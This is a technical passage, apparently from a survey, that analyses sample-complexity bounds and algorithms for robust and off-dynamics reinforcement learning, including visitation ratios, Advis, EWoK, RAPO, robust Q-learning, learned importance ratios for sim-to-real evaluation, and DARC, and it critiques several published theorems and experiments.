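He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, replace the zero-value condition with a number that measures how hard the true environment is to explore. For a given policy, let dₜ(s) be the probability of being in state s at step t in the true environment, and qₜ(s) the same probability under the worst kernel for that policy. Their visitation ratio is

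C = the largest value of qₜ(s)/dₜ(s) over all policies, steps and states.

C is related to the marginalised weight m(s) but is defined step by step. It can be small even when trajectory weights are very large. In the slip example without motor failures, C is 1 because slipping never changes the robot's state, yet the weight of a run can be as high as 2⁵⁰.

A learner must visit a state enough times to learn how to act there. If it visits the state C times as often in the worst-case environment as in the true one, mistakes there matter C times more than the state's share of the data suggests. He and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret whose main term grows with √(Cn), and a lower bound that grows at the same rate, for sets based on total variation, KL and chi-squared divergence. The number of episodes needed for accuracy ε is therefore proportional to C/ε² in the hardest problems. They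 also construct problems with A actions in which C is 4ᴬ, or about a million for ten actions.

The visitation ratio also explains why the wreck state in Lu et al. is harmless. He et al. show that when such a state exists, a total variation adversary never raises the probability of moving to any other state. The states where decisions matter are therefore no more common in the worst case than in the data.

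A small experiment varies C while keeping the best robust value at 1/2. From the start, the agent enters a risky state with probability b and otherwise takes a safe route that earns 1/2. In the risky state, one action earns 1 with probability 5/6 and each of nine others earns 1 with probability 1/2. An adversary with δ = 1/3 raises the probability of entering the risky state to b + 1/3 and lowers the chances of success to 1/2 and 1/6. The visitation ratio is largest for the state that the agent reaches when the best action fails:

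C = (b + 1/3)(1/2) / (b/6) = 3 + 1/b.

The learner had 1,000 episodes. If b is 0.5, C is 5 and about 500 episodes reach the risky state. If b is 0.01, C is 103 and only about ten do, or one per action, which is far too few to tell a success rate of 5/6 from one of 1/2. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the learned policies fell further below the optimum as C grew. The experiment tested only He and colleagues' own algorithm, so the claim that no other algorithm can avoid the problem depends on the lower bound.

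### A corridor that tests a later bound

In *ORVIT*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang claim to remove the visitation ratio. For chi-squared sets that limit the divergence at each state and action to δ, they bound the number of transitions needed by T⁵(1 + δ)SA/ε², up to constants and logarithmic factors, and give a matching lower bound. They say this requires no assumption about coverage, which is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' proof that C is unavoidable for the same kind of set.

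A simple example suggests that C cannot be removed. In a 100-step episode, a robot walks down a corridor for up to 98 steps. In the true environment, it escapes at each step with probability 1/2 and then earns a reward of 1 at every remaining step. If it reaches the end of the corridor, it must choose between two doors without knowing which one gives a reward of 1 and which gives nothing.

With δ = 1, the adversary can make escape impossible, because the divergence is then 0.5²/0.5 + 0.5²/0.5 = 1. It will do so, since escaping is worth at least 2 and the doors at most 1. In the worst case, the robot therefore always reaches the doors, and its robust value is 1 or 0 depending on which door it chooses. In the true environment, it reaches them once in 2⁹⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁹) episodes, and until it does, the learner can only guess which door is better.

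With 102 states, two actions and ε = 1/4, Ghosh and colleagues' formula gives about 7 × 10¹¹ episodes. Either their notation hides a constant that grows exponentially with the horizon, or the theorem is wrong as printed. He and colleagues' bound does not have this problem, because C is 2⁹⁸ in the corridor. Ghosh and colleagues also found that their algorithm had lower regret than He and colleagues' in a gambling problem and on a small frozen lake. Those results are useful evidence about the algorithm, but they cannot support a bound meant to cover every environment.

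### Where exponential factors come from

For KL sets, Ghosh and colleagues' upper bound on the number of transitions contains a factor of exp(2T²). Their lower bound, which their theorem and table state differently, has no exponential factor in T in either version. They still attribute such factors to the difficulty of the problem rather than to the proof. This is partly right, because exponential factors in this field have at least three sources.

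One source is the real difficulty of reaching a state. The corridor works equally well with a KL budget of log 2 ≈ 0.69 per step, so a learner that can only interact may need exponentially many episodes. But exp(2T²) is far larger than the corridor requires, at about 10⁸⁷ for T = 10. If the smallest positive transition probability, p_min, is 0.1, no per-step ratio can exceed 10, so C is at most 10¹⁰ for the same T. The bound of He et al. would then suggest a factor of that size, so most of exp(2T²) looks like an artefact.

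Another source is the logarithm in the formula for the KL worst case, −λ log E_P[exp(−V/λ)] − λβ. A small error in the average changes the logarithm a lot if the average is tiny, and a simple proof uses the smallest average that the range of V allows. In the slip example, λ is 1.233 and returns lie between −50 and 0, so such a proof must allow for a factor of exp(50/1.233), or about 4 × 10¹⁷. But a slip and a clean step differ in value by only 1, so their exponentials differ by a factor of only 2.25.

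A better proof uses relative errors. If the estimated probability of every possible next state is within 10 per cent of its true value, then the estimated average of exp(−V/λ) is also within 10 per cent of its true value, for any V. The number of samples needed for that accuracy is proportional to 1/p_min and does not depend on the horizon.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares sample complexity bounds for learners with a generative model, which can sample from any state directly. Early upper bounds had a factor of exp(1/(1 − γ)), about 5 × 10²¹ for γ = 0.98. Later proofs replaced it with powers of 1/p_min and 1/(1 − γ), so in this setting the exponential dependence on the horizon was an artefact of the earlier proofs.

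The budget β is the third source, and its exponential factor is unavoidable. Making a next state of probability p certain requires a KL divergence of log(1/p). A budget of β can therefore turn an outcome that happens once in e^β samples into a certainty, and the learner must draw about that many samples to see it. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound that contains βe^β for budgets between 1 − γ and log(1/p_min). The factor is mild for small budgets. With the wet floor's budget of 0.044, p_min = 0.1 and γ = 0.98, the hardest problems need between 2 and 13 times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning, according to their formulas and ignoring constants and logarithms.

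Once the budget reaches log(1/p_min), the adversary can make the worst possible next state certain everywhere. The learner then only has to learn which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. Wang and colleagues show that the samples needed are proportional to SA/p_min, regardless of the accuracy required.

### Learning a policy and evaluating one

All these theorems concern learning a policy that does well against an uncertainty set. The algorithms estimate P and work backwards through Bellman equations, which express each state's value in terms of the values of the possible next states. They never multiply ratios along a trajectory, so their bounds do not apply to trajectory weights.

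A bound can be favourable even where reweighting is practically impossible. If the robot that slips with probability 0.1 faces a KL budget of log 10 ≈ 2.3 per step, the adversary makes it slip every time, for a value of −50. A few dozen transitions are enough to show that slips can happen, and the value can then be computed from the Bellman equations. Reweighting would need a recorded run with 50 slips, since every other run has a weight of zero, and the probability of such a run is 10⁻⁵⁰.

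Conversely, learning the best robust policy in the corridor takes an astronomical number of episodes, but reweighting a few hundred runs gives a good estimate of how a given policy would do if the chance of escape fell from 0.50 to 0.49. The per-step ratios are then 0.98 and 1.02, and the second moment of the trajectory weight is at most 1.04. The doors hardly affect the estimate, because almost no run reaches them in either environment.

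A learned policy can cope with changes that its data could not be used to evaluate, as with Chow and colleagues' moved obstacles. In another example, He and colleagues trained robust and non-robust policies on a frozen lake, a grid where the agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise slides to one side. They tested the policies on lakes that reversed the intended direction up to 30 per cent of the time. In most cells, moving backwards was impossible during training, so the test lakes violated the support condition and lay outside every KL and chi-squared set. The robust policies still beat the non-robust ones in most cases.

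## Experiments that reuse data from the unperturbed environment

The algorithms Advis, EWoK and RAPO train robust policies on runs from the true environment. Advis weights the recorded runs, while EWoK and RAPO alter one transition at a time. Except in one small grid world, their experiments measure how the trained policies perform under changed conditions, not how accurately the algorithms estimated that performance during training.

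### Weighting training runs for corrupted observations

Advis, short for Adversarial Importance Sampling, defends an agent against an attacker who falsifies its observations. The attacker can shift each observation by at most ε but cannot change the environment. The transition kernel therefore cancels, as with the degraded sensors described earlier, and the ratio at each step is between two action probabilities.

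The reasoning behind trajectory weights also applies here because the weight is still a product of per-step ratios. Computing it no longer requires the transition probabilities, and the support condition always holds because the policies draw their actions from normal distributions, which give every action a positive density. But the weights can be as unstable as those for the shifted motor noise described earlier.

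Andam and colleagues approximate the action probabilities under the worst attack in two stages. They first use convex relaxation, which computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output over a range of inputs. This gives an interval containing every mean action the attacker could cause, although the interval may be wider than necessary. They then pick a mean from the interval separately for each recorded action. If the action has a positive advantage, meaning it did better than the policy's average in that state, they pick the mean farthest from the action, which makes the action unlikely. Otherwise they pick the nearest mean, which makes the action likely.

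Suppose the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attacks can move the mean anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. For a good action at 0.3, using a mean of −0.5 gives a ratio of 0.76. For a bad action at 1.0, using a mean of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.45.

Advis multiplies these ratios and estimates the worst-case return from the weighted runs. It then adds a penalty based on this estimate to the training objective of PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Andam and colleagues tried three penalties. One rewards a high worst-case estimate, another is the squared gap between the ordinary return and this estimate, and the last counts the gap only when the estimate is lower than the ordinary return.

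The experiments also limit variance by raising ε gradually, from zero to its full size over the first 75 per cent of training. A small ε keeps the ratios close to 1 while the policy is still fragile. By the time ε is large, the policy should react less to false readings, which also limits the ratios. The competing methods used the same schedule, so the comparison does not show how much the schedule helps.

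### The worst-case probabilities do not form a policy

Andam and colleagues describe their estimators of worst-case performance as unbiased or consistent. The importance-sampling identity supports this only if the numerator of each ratio is the action density of an actual policy. A real attacker falsifies the observation before the agent draws its action, so the mean of the action distribution cannot depend on which action is drawn. Advis chooses the mean after the action is known, so its numerator is generally not the action density of an actual policy.

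The resulting function need not integrate to 1. In the example above, it integrates to 0.62 if every action has a positive advantage, to 1.40 if none does, and to a value in between otherwise. Exact advantages average zero under the policy, so they cannot all be positive. But in any state where the choice of action makes no difference, they are all zero and the integral is 1.40.

A single step with rewards shows the effect on the estimate. Let actions within 0.674 of zero, which are half of all actions, earn 11 and the rest earn 9. The policy's value is 10. The strongest real attack moves the mean to 0.5 or −0.5, which reduces the share of good actions from 50 to 45 per cent and the value to 9.9. Advis's worst-case function has a total of 0.377 over the good actions and 0.862 over the bad ones, so with unlimited data the ordinary estimate converges to

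0.377 × 11 + 0.862 × 9 ≈ 11.9.

This "worst case" return is higher than the return without an attack because the two totals add up to 1.24 instead of 1 and all the rewards are positive. Over 50 such steps, the average weight would exceed 40,000.

A further difficulty is that PPO estimates each advantage from the rewards that follow the action. The same action in the same state can therefore get a different mean depending on how the run continued, so the numerator is not a fixed function of state and action.

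Self-normalisation removes much of the error. Dividing 11.9 by 1.24 gives 9.6, which is below 9.9 and so errs on the side of caution. But the estimate is still not consistent for the worst attack, because no attack on the observations could produce those action frequencies. When the integral also differs between states, dividing by the total weight gives too much influence to runs that pass through states where the integral is large.

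Another fix is to weight advantages instead of rewards. In the example, the weighted advantages sum to 0.377 − 0.862 = −0.485, which would put the worst case at about 9.5. For a single step, this calculation cannot overstate the value under attack, because it uses the lowest possible density for every positive advantage and the highest for the rest. Radial, the earlier method from which Advis takes its formula, applies the ratios to advantages, but Advis applies them to returns and so loses this guarantee.

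The missing guarantee matters for the last of the three penalties, which is zero whenever the worst-case estimate exceeds the ordinary return. In the example, this penalty would therefore not push the policy to become more robust. Andam and colleagues say that such cases can occur early in training because of exploration, but in the example the estimate would still exceed the return with unlimited data.

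### Returns under 2,328 learned attackers

Andam and colleagues trained agents to control three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained each method for 2 million steps with three random seeds. The attackers were also learning algorithms, of three types. The first estimates the value of the agent's actions and searches for false readings that lead to bad actions. The second learns the false readings by reinforcement learning. The third learns which bad action to aim for, then searches for a reading that causes it. Andam and colleagues tried 776 combinations of attacker type and settings with three seeds each, or 2,328 attackers per agent, and tested each attacker over 1,000 episodes.

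The large number of attackers matters because attacks transferred poorly. The settings that produced the strongest attacks on one agent were often weak against another, so an agent tested against a small set of attackers can look robust because none of them was tuned for it. Earlier studies had typically used between 30 and about 200 attackers.

The table shows the average return under the strongest attack and without an attack. "Best rival" means the best of five earlier methods in that column.

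| Task | Advis, strongest attack | Best rival, strongest attack | Advis, no attack | Best rival, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,111 | 4,028 (Radial) | 4,781 | 5,666 (WocaR-RL) |
| Hopper | 1,569 | 1,129 (SA-Reg) | 2,600 | 3,555 (SA-Reg) |
| Walker2d | 2,155 | 1,624 (PA-ATLA) | 4,627 | 6,403 (WocaR-RL) |

Advis had the highest return under the strongest attack in all three tasks, by 2 per cent in HalfCheetah, 39 per cent in Hopper and 33 per cent in Walker2d. But without attacks, its return was 16 to 28 per cent below the best rival's, and in Hopper it was the lowest of all six methods. WocaR-RL, which trains an extra network to estimate worst-case values, had the highest return without attacks in two tasks, but its return under attack fell to −89 in HalfCheetah and 185 in Walker2d.

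Results varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,463 for Advis under its strongest Walker2d attack. Averaging over a thousand episodes still gives a fairly precise estimate for a given agent, but the paper doesn't separately report the spread across the three trained agents. A second round of training could easily reverse the 2 per cent lead in HalfCheetah.

Advis's lead in Walker2d also depends on a single type of attack. PA-ATLA, which trains against a learned adversary, had higher returns than Advis under the other two types (4,701 versus 2,155, and 3,737 versus 3,620). Under attackers that estimate action values, PA-ATLA's return fell to 1,624, while Advis's was 3,190. When Andam and colleagues averaged returns over the strongest few per cent of attackers instead of taking the minimum, Advis led throughout in HalfCheetah and Hopper. In Walker2d, it beat SA-Reg, which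 penalises changes in the policy's output, only when the average covered no more than the strongest 2 per cent.

Two features of the design may favour Advis. It collected data from five parallel environments, while its rivals used two, so its batches were larger. Andam and colleagues also chose each method's final settings by its performance against the full set of attackers, then reported results against the same set. This inflates every method's results, but more so for methods with many settings to choose from, and Advis had more than SA-Reg or Radial, its closest competitors.

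Supplementary tests used only attackers that estimate action values. With another training algorithm, A3C, Advis again had the highest returns under the worst attack, although in Hopper its return was 996 and SA-Reg's was 992. Its advantage shrank when attacks were larger than those used in training. In Hopper, it led SA-Reg by 250 at the training budget of ε = 0.075 but by only 37 at ε = 0.1.

Both self-normalised estimators generally gave more robust policies than the per-decision one, especially against the strongest attacks, and the self-normalised per-decision version had the lowest variance. The lower variance of self-normalised weights would be enough to predict this robustness, but the integrals that differ from 1 could also explain it. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations because they never compare an estimated worst-case return with the actual return under attack.

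### Resampling one transition at a time

Advis leaves the recorded runs as they are and corrects for them afterwards. The alternative is to change each run while it is happening. Wang and colleagues, who derived the exponential form of the worst kernel described earlier, turned it into an algorithm called EWoK, for "Estimated Worst Kernel". Each step of a run goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action.
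2. The simulator draws N candidate next states from the true kernel, all from the same state and action.
3. The algorithm selects one candidate with probability proportional to exp(−V/κ), where V is the current estimate of the candidate's value and κ plays the part of λ in the earlier formula.
4. The run continues from the selected state, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the result.

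The published version subtracts the candidates' average value from V before taking the exponential. This doesn't affect the selection, because it multiplies all N weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1.

Since each selected state comes approximately from the perturbed kernel, the finished run needs no weight, and no product of ratios can build up. The price is a bias from using N candidates instead of the full distribution. In the slip example, selecting a slip with 2.25 times the weight of a clean step gives these results over 50 steps:

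| Candidates per step | Probability of a slip | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | −5.0 |
| 5 | 0.169 | −8.4 |
| 10 | 0.183 | −9.2 |
| 15 | 0.189 | −9.4 |
| 100 | 0.198 | −9.9 |
| Exact perturbed kernel | 0.200 | −10.0 |

The bias makes the wet floor look safer than it is and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. With ten candidates per step, the average of 1,000 runs has a standard error of 0.09, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary weighted estimator. This is as good as direct runs in the perturbed environment.

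This stability requires much more access to the environment. EWoK needs the resettable simulator or fitted model, and a policy that can act from any state the algorithm selects. An analyst with only a log of a human operator or a real dam has neither, and must weight the log instead. Weighting also lets the analyst reuse one log for many perturbed environments, whereas resampling needs new runs for each.

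Resampling does not escape the support condition either, because the candidates all come from the true kernel.

### EWoK's tests on a cliff, a pole and a walker

The one test with a known correct answer used Cliff Walking, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling off an edge. Wang and colleagues made the agent move in its intended direction with probability 0.9, in the opposite direction with probability 0.02, and to each side with probability 0.04. Under the best policy for this environment, the agent walks along the edge, while under the best robust policy it keeps away from the edge. EWoK, with five candidates per step, learned a policy close to the best robust policy.

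Resampling probably did not simulate the worst kernel accurately. Under the test's KL budget of 0.4, an adversary can raise the probability of a 2 per cent outcome to about 24 per cent. But such an outcome appears among five candidates less than 10 per cent of the time, so resampling cannot select it more often than that. The resulting milder adversary was evidently enough to move the agent away from the edge.

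Larger tests had no exact answer to compare with. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Wang and colleagues added noise to make the simulator random and drew 15 candidates per step. They tested the trained agents with more noise and with different masses, pole lengths and gravity. EWoK held up better than standard training. It also held up better than domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training, even though that method trained a separate agent for each parameter and EWoK trained once, without any of the changes.

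The EWoK experiments covered three tasks with a simulated walker, using ten candidates per step and two standard training algorithms, with ten seeds for one algorithm and five for the other. As the average noise in the walker's actions moved away from zero, EWoK lost less reward than standard training. It also generally did better on walkers with altered bodies, including some with up to 100 times the joint damping used in training. On the running task, EWoK earned less than standard training in the true environment and more in perturbed ones, a trade-off similar to Advis's.

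Using too few candidates brought little benefit, but adding more did not always help. Lowering κ made the walker more robust up to a point, but lowering it further could make policies too cautious. Drawing the extra candidates lengthened training on the walker from about five hours to six, or from six to seven, depending on the training algorithm. The increase would be larger with a slower simulator.

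Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these perturbations do not fit the KL sets in their theory. Like the tests with moved obstacles described earlier, these tests support cautious training, but not the use of resampled runs to predict returns.

### RAPO's weighted ensemble of simulators

EWoK has no effect in a deterministic simulator, because all N candidate next states are identical. Kim and Sreenath get different next states by using an ensemble of deterministic simulators with different physical parameters, such as mass and friction. Their algorithm, robust adversarial policy optimisation (RAPO), applies exponential weights at two levels.

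The first level determines which simulators to use. RAPO samples recorded states and actions, runs one step from each in every simulator, and averages the estimated values of the resulting states. It then multiplies each simulator's prior weight by exp(−βh), where h is that simulator's average value and β is set by a KL budget. For example, with β = 0.5, two simulators with equal prior weights and average values of 10 and 8 get 27 and 73 per cent of the total weight.

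At the second level, RAPO draws several next states from the weighted ensemble for each recorded state and action, then uses the formula given earlier to compute the worst expected value within a second KL budget. In the printed algorithm, the runs come from the unaltered environment and only the value targets change, although Kim and Sreenath describe this step as steering runs towards bad outcomes. RAPO therefore doesn't multiply ratios along a run here either, but it does need every simulator in the ensemble to be able to start from any recorded state.

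The formula uses a value of η (1/λ in the earlier notation) for each state and action. RAPO trains an adversarial network to predict η instead of searching for it. The network's printed objective seems to have the wrong sign. The correct η maximises the dual expression given earlier, but the printed objective trains the network to minimise the value target containing that expression. In the earlier example, with next states worth 10 or 0, the expression reaches its maximum of 8 at η = 0.081. At η = 0.01 it is only 4.5, even though the adversary's kernel is then almost the same as the true one. Minimising the expression would therefore push η towards zero and give targets far below the true worst case.

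RAPO avoids this outcome because a bisection step adjusts each predicted η to fit the budget before the formula uses it. This makes it unclear how much the network itself contributes. Kim and Sreenath found that RAPO was less robust without the network, but in that comparison they replaced the network with a search for η that they cut short to save time.

Tests of RAPO on another simulated walker scaled its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values, with five seeds per setting. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the range covered in training, RAPO performed about as well as standard PPO. Outside that range, it did better than PPO, domain randomisation and two earlier robust methods. Removing either level of weights made the policy less robust, and removing both caused the steepest decline.

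A harder test used a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a cable. During training the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. For the test, Kim and Sreenath doubled both limits and the strength of random disturbances. Average tracking error rose from 7.6 to 9.4 cm for RAPO, from 7.8 to 14.6 cm for domain randomisation, and from 7.5 to 18.2 cm for standard PPO. These errors exclude crashes, which makes the methods that crashed more look better than they were.

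RAPO never crashed, while domain randomisation crashed in 12 per cent of episodes and PPO in 40 per cent. The paper bases these rates on 20 episodes, although 12 per cent of 20 is not a whole number. If there were only 20, a policy that crashed 12 per cent of the time would still have about an 8 per cent chance of avoiding a crash in all of them. The evidence that RAPO is safer than PPO is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is safer than domain randomisation.

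### Resampling without a simulator

An algorithm can use resampling without a simulator if it changes only what the agent learns from each transition, not the run itself. In *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised October 2026), Jiao and Li do this with a single long run from the true environment. They adapt Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimated value for each state and action and adjusts it after every transition, using the estimated value of the next state.

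The experiments use the total variation sets described earlier, in which the worst kernel moves probability δ from the most valuable next states to the least valuable state anywhere in the environment. To imitate this kernel, the algorithm sometimes replaces a valuable next state with the least valuable one when it updates its estimates. The run itself continues from the state that actually occurred.

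In the earlier example, the next state is worth 10 or 4 with equal probability, δ is 0.1 and the worst state is worth 0. When the better state occurs, the algorithm treats it as the worst state 20 per cent of the time. The average value in the updates is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, the same as under the worst kernel.

The algorithm must learn which next states count as valuable and how often to replace them. For each state and action, it tries a threshold, counts how often the next state's value exceeds it, and adjusts the threshold until this happens with a probability of about δ. The correct threshold depends on the value estimates, which keep changing, so the algorithm works in stages and uses a fixed, older set of estimates in each. It needs to store only a few numbers for each state and action rather than a full table of transition probabilities.

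Unlike weighting or EWoK, this method can handle some transitions that never occur in the true environment. The worst state need not be reachable from the current one, because the update uses only the worst state's estimated value, which the algorithm can learn from visits elsewhere in the run.

However, the run does have to visit every state and try every action there. Jiao and Li prove that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a sufficient number of transitions for accuracy ε is

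1/(μ_min ε² (1 − γ)³ max(1 − γ, δ)) + t_mix/(μ_min (1 − γ)).

Here μ_min is the long-run frequency of the rarest combination of state and action, and t_mix measures how long the run takes to become nearly independent of where it started. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and μ_min = 0.001, the first term is a billion transitions. Making the rarest combination ten times as rare makes this term ten times as large. The bound gives no guarantee if the run never visits the state that the adversary would choose.

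## Tests with ratios learned from two environments

The algorithms in the last section used no data from the conditions they prepared policies for. Sometimes such data can be collected, as when engineers have both a robot and a simulator of it. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) notes that in practice nobody knows the real or the simulated distribution explicitly. But the per-step ratio can be learned from samples of both environments.

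Most of the studies below use plentiful simulator runs to predict what will happen on the robot. In these studies, P is the simulator and Q is the robot, so the "perturbed" environment need not be the worse one.

### Two classifiers and a ratio

Suppose the analyst pools equal numbers of transitions from the two environments and trains a classifier to guess where each one came from. Let d_P(s, a) and d_Q(s, a) be the share of each dataset in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a transition came from the perturbed environment are

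odds(s, a, s′) = [d_Q(s, a) · Q(s′ | s, a)] / [d_P(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a)].

These odds mix two things: how likely the transition is, and how often the agent was in a position to make it. A second classifier, which sees only s and a, isolates the second part:

odds(s, a) = d_Q(s, a) / d_P(s, a).

Dividing the first odds by the second leaves Q(s′ | s, a)/P(s′ | s, a). If the datasets differ in size, both odds contain the same extra factor, which cancels.

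For example, take 1,000 transitions from the dry floor and 1,000 from the wet one. The dry log has 500 transitions on tile A, of which 50 are slips, and the wet log has 900, of which 180 are slips. The odds that a slip on tile A came from the wet floor are 180/50 = 3.6, and the odds that any transition on tile A did are 900/500 = 1.8. Dividing the first by the second gives 2, which is the ratio of the slip rates, 0.2 and 0.1. The division also corrects for different policies, because d_P and d_Q include the action frequencies.

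In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues used this pair of classifiers to train policies for a changed environment. Dropping the second classifier made their results considerably worse on a simulated arm with a broken joint. They also built two versions of a small grid, with the effects of "up" and "down" swapped in one state. Under a random policy, the next states were equally frequent in both versions, so an earlier method whose classifier ignored the action never succeeded. Their method succeeded in 80 per cent of trials.

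Large ratios are hard to learn this way because they depend on small differences between probabilities close to 1. A classifier that gives 0.999 instead of 0.9995 cuts the odds from 1,999 to 999.

Katdare and colleagues fit the ratios directly by convex risk minimisation, finding the positive function g that maximises E_Q[log g] − E_P[g]. An outcome with probability p under P and q under Q contributes q log g − p g, which is largest at g = q/p. For a slip, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, this is 0.2 log g − 0.1g, which is largest at g = 2. They fit one function to (s, a, s′) and another to (s, a), then divide the first by the second, as with the classifiers.

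### When learned ratios add information

The data from the perturbed environment limit the accuracy of a learned ratio, however many runs come from the true environment. Suppose the 1,000 wet transitions are 20 complete runs of the policy the analyst wants to evaluate. The average of their returns has a standard error of 0.63. If the analyst instead fits a single slip ratio to those transitions and uses it to reweight unlimited dry runs, the estimate converges to −50 times the slip frequency in the wet data. This equals the average of the 20 wet returns, so the dry runs do not improve the estimate.

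Learned ratios are more useful when the perturbed data come from a different policy. For example, engineers may have recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control and want to know how well a new controller would perform. The recordings show how the arm responds, and the simulator can run the new controller as often as they like.

### The 2021 study

This is how Katdare and colleagues used their ratios, first with a second simulated environment as the target and then with a real robot.

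In a grid world, the agent moved as intended with probability 0.7 in the simulator and 0.9 in the target. The learned ratios became more accurate with more data, and larger grids needed more of it. Over 200 steps, the predictions stayed accurate across a range of policies, while ordinary off-policy importance sampling on the target data worked well only for policies close to the one that collected the data.

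The learned ratios tended to predict returns better than the exact ones did. Katdare and colleagues suggest that this happened because nothing forced their network's ratios to average 1. The variance of the exact weights is a fuller explanation. Away from the walls, the exact ratios are 0.9/0.7 and 0.1/0.3, so the second moment of the weight grows by a factor of 1.19 per step and reaches about 10¹⁵ after 200 steps. A network that pulls extreme ratios towards 1 adds some bias but greatly reduces the variance, as capping the weights does.

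The next tests changed gravity in Cartpole from 10 m/s² to values between 7.5 and 15, and doubled or halved the links of Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm. The predicted returns were close to the true ones and generally better than those from a dynamics model fitted to the same target data. In Cartpole, however, the predictions worsened as the difference between the environments grew.

These results are hard to attribute to importance sampling. The standard versions of both simulators are deterministic, and the paper mentions no added noise. With different gravity, the same state and action almost always lead to a different next state, so the exact ratio is zero for nearly every simulated transition. The study's error bounds assume that ratios lie between two positive limits, so they don't apply here. The network must have smoothed across neighbouring states, and the importance-sampling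 identity does not determine how good the resulting predictions should be.

The last test used a real Kinova arm with seven joints. A simple controller moved it to five goals, ten times each. The average return on the robot was −0.911. The simulator alone predicted −1.181, an error of 30 per cent. The learned ratios changed the prediction to −1.095, an error of 20 per cent, which removed about a third of the error. The two predictions differ by 0.086, which is less than the standard deviation of either (0.170 and 0.101), and the paper does not specify what those standard deviations were taken over. It also gives no figure for the robot data beyond calling it a small amount, so the result cannot show how much data such a correction needs.

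The bounds suggest that the method could need a lot of data. The error of the learned ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The bound on the error in the predicted return also grows exponentially with the horizon, because errors in the ratios multiply along a run.

### Replacing the product with visit frequencies

The 2023 successor, *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, avoids that product with marginalised weights, which compare how often the policy visits a state in the two environments. Its method, β-DICE, learns a weight w(s, a) for each state and action and applies it to the simulated rewards. These weights can be well behaved even when both environments are deterministic, because different paths can still pass through the same regions.

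Learning w requires a balance condition like the one described earlier for marginalised weights. The condition needs states and actions distributed as in the simulator, but next states from the robot, and no dataset has this combination. β-DICE creates it by weighting each recorded robot transition by β(s, a), the share of time the policy spends at that state-action pair in the simulator divided by that pair's share of the robot data. Samples from both distributions are available, so convex risk minimisation can fit β directly. The algorithm then searches for the w that best satisfies the balance condition.

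The simulated tests used altered versions of Taxi, Cartpole, Reacher and HalfCheetah as the "real" environment, chosen so that the unaltered simulator's predictions were typically off by 9 to 45 per cent. In the test on a physical Kinova arm, people moved the arm by remote control to collect data, and the method predicted how well an automatic controller would perform at ten locations. The table shows the mean squared errors of three other methods, which learn marginalised weights without a simulator, as multiples of β-DICE's error.

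| Task | Simulator without correction | Best of the three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 26 | 10 |
| Cartpole | 41 | 22 |
| Reacher | 980 | 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 40,000 | 3 |
| Kinova arm | 2.6 | 8 |

The improvement was much smaller on the real arm than in simulation. On the arm, β-DICE's error, after taking square roots, was about 60 per cent of the simulator's, and all three rivals did worse than the uncorrected simulator. The HalfCheetah result looks almost too good. If the simulator was off by at most 45 per cent, an error 200 times smaller is at most about 0.2 per cent, which is surprisingly low for a method whose paper lists high variance among its limitations.

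The method also needs robot data that cover the relevant states and actions well. In the simulated tests, its accuracy fell as the two environments diverged, and the decline became significant once they differed by more than 60 per cent. (A later passage in the paper reports the opposite trend, but the explanation it gives fits the first version.)

### Why a corrected reward is not a value estimate

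Eysenbach and colleagues learned the same per-step ratio but used it differently. Their algorithm, DARC, adds its logarithm to the reward at each step:

corrected reward = r + log[Q(s′ | s, a)/P(s′ | s, a)].

The agent practises in P and receives a penalty for transitions that are less likely in Q than in P, so it learns to avoid behaviour that works only in P. The formula for the penalty comes from minimising a KL divergence between the agent's trajectories in P and an ideal distribution that follows Q's dynamics and favours high returns. The objective also rewards the policy for keeping its actions random.

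Using the logarithm makes training more stable because the product of ratios becomes a sum. In the slip example, the standard deviation of the trajectory weight is about 14, while that of its logarithm is 1.7. But the average corrected return is not the policy's value in Q, because it is still an average over trajectories from P. For a fixed policy, the correction lowers the average by D(P‖Q) at each step, or 0.037 in the slip example. Over 50 steps, the average corrected return is −5 − 1.8 = −6.8, while the policy's value in Q is −10.

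The corrected return can also change in the wrong direction. If each slip earned +1 instead of −1, the value would rise from 5 on the dry floor to 10 on the wet one, but the corrected return would fall from 5 to 3.2. The correction depends on how much the two environments differ, not on which is better for the agent.

What the corrected return does provide is a lower bound on a different quantity. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

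log E_Q[exp(G)] = log E_P[W exp(G)] ≥ E_P[G + log W].

In the slip example, the left side is −6.76 and the right side is −6.83, so the bound is tight. But the left side is well above the policy's value of −10, because exponentials give most weight to the best runs.

A test with a simulated humanoid shows the difference between training and evaluation. The task reward was always zero, so every policy had a value of zero in both environments. Episodes lasted 300 steps in the practice environment but ended at the first fall in the target environment. DARC taught the humanoid to stay upright for nearly the whole episode, because an episode that continued after a fall could only have come from the practice environment.

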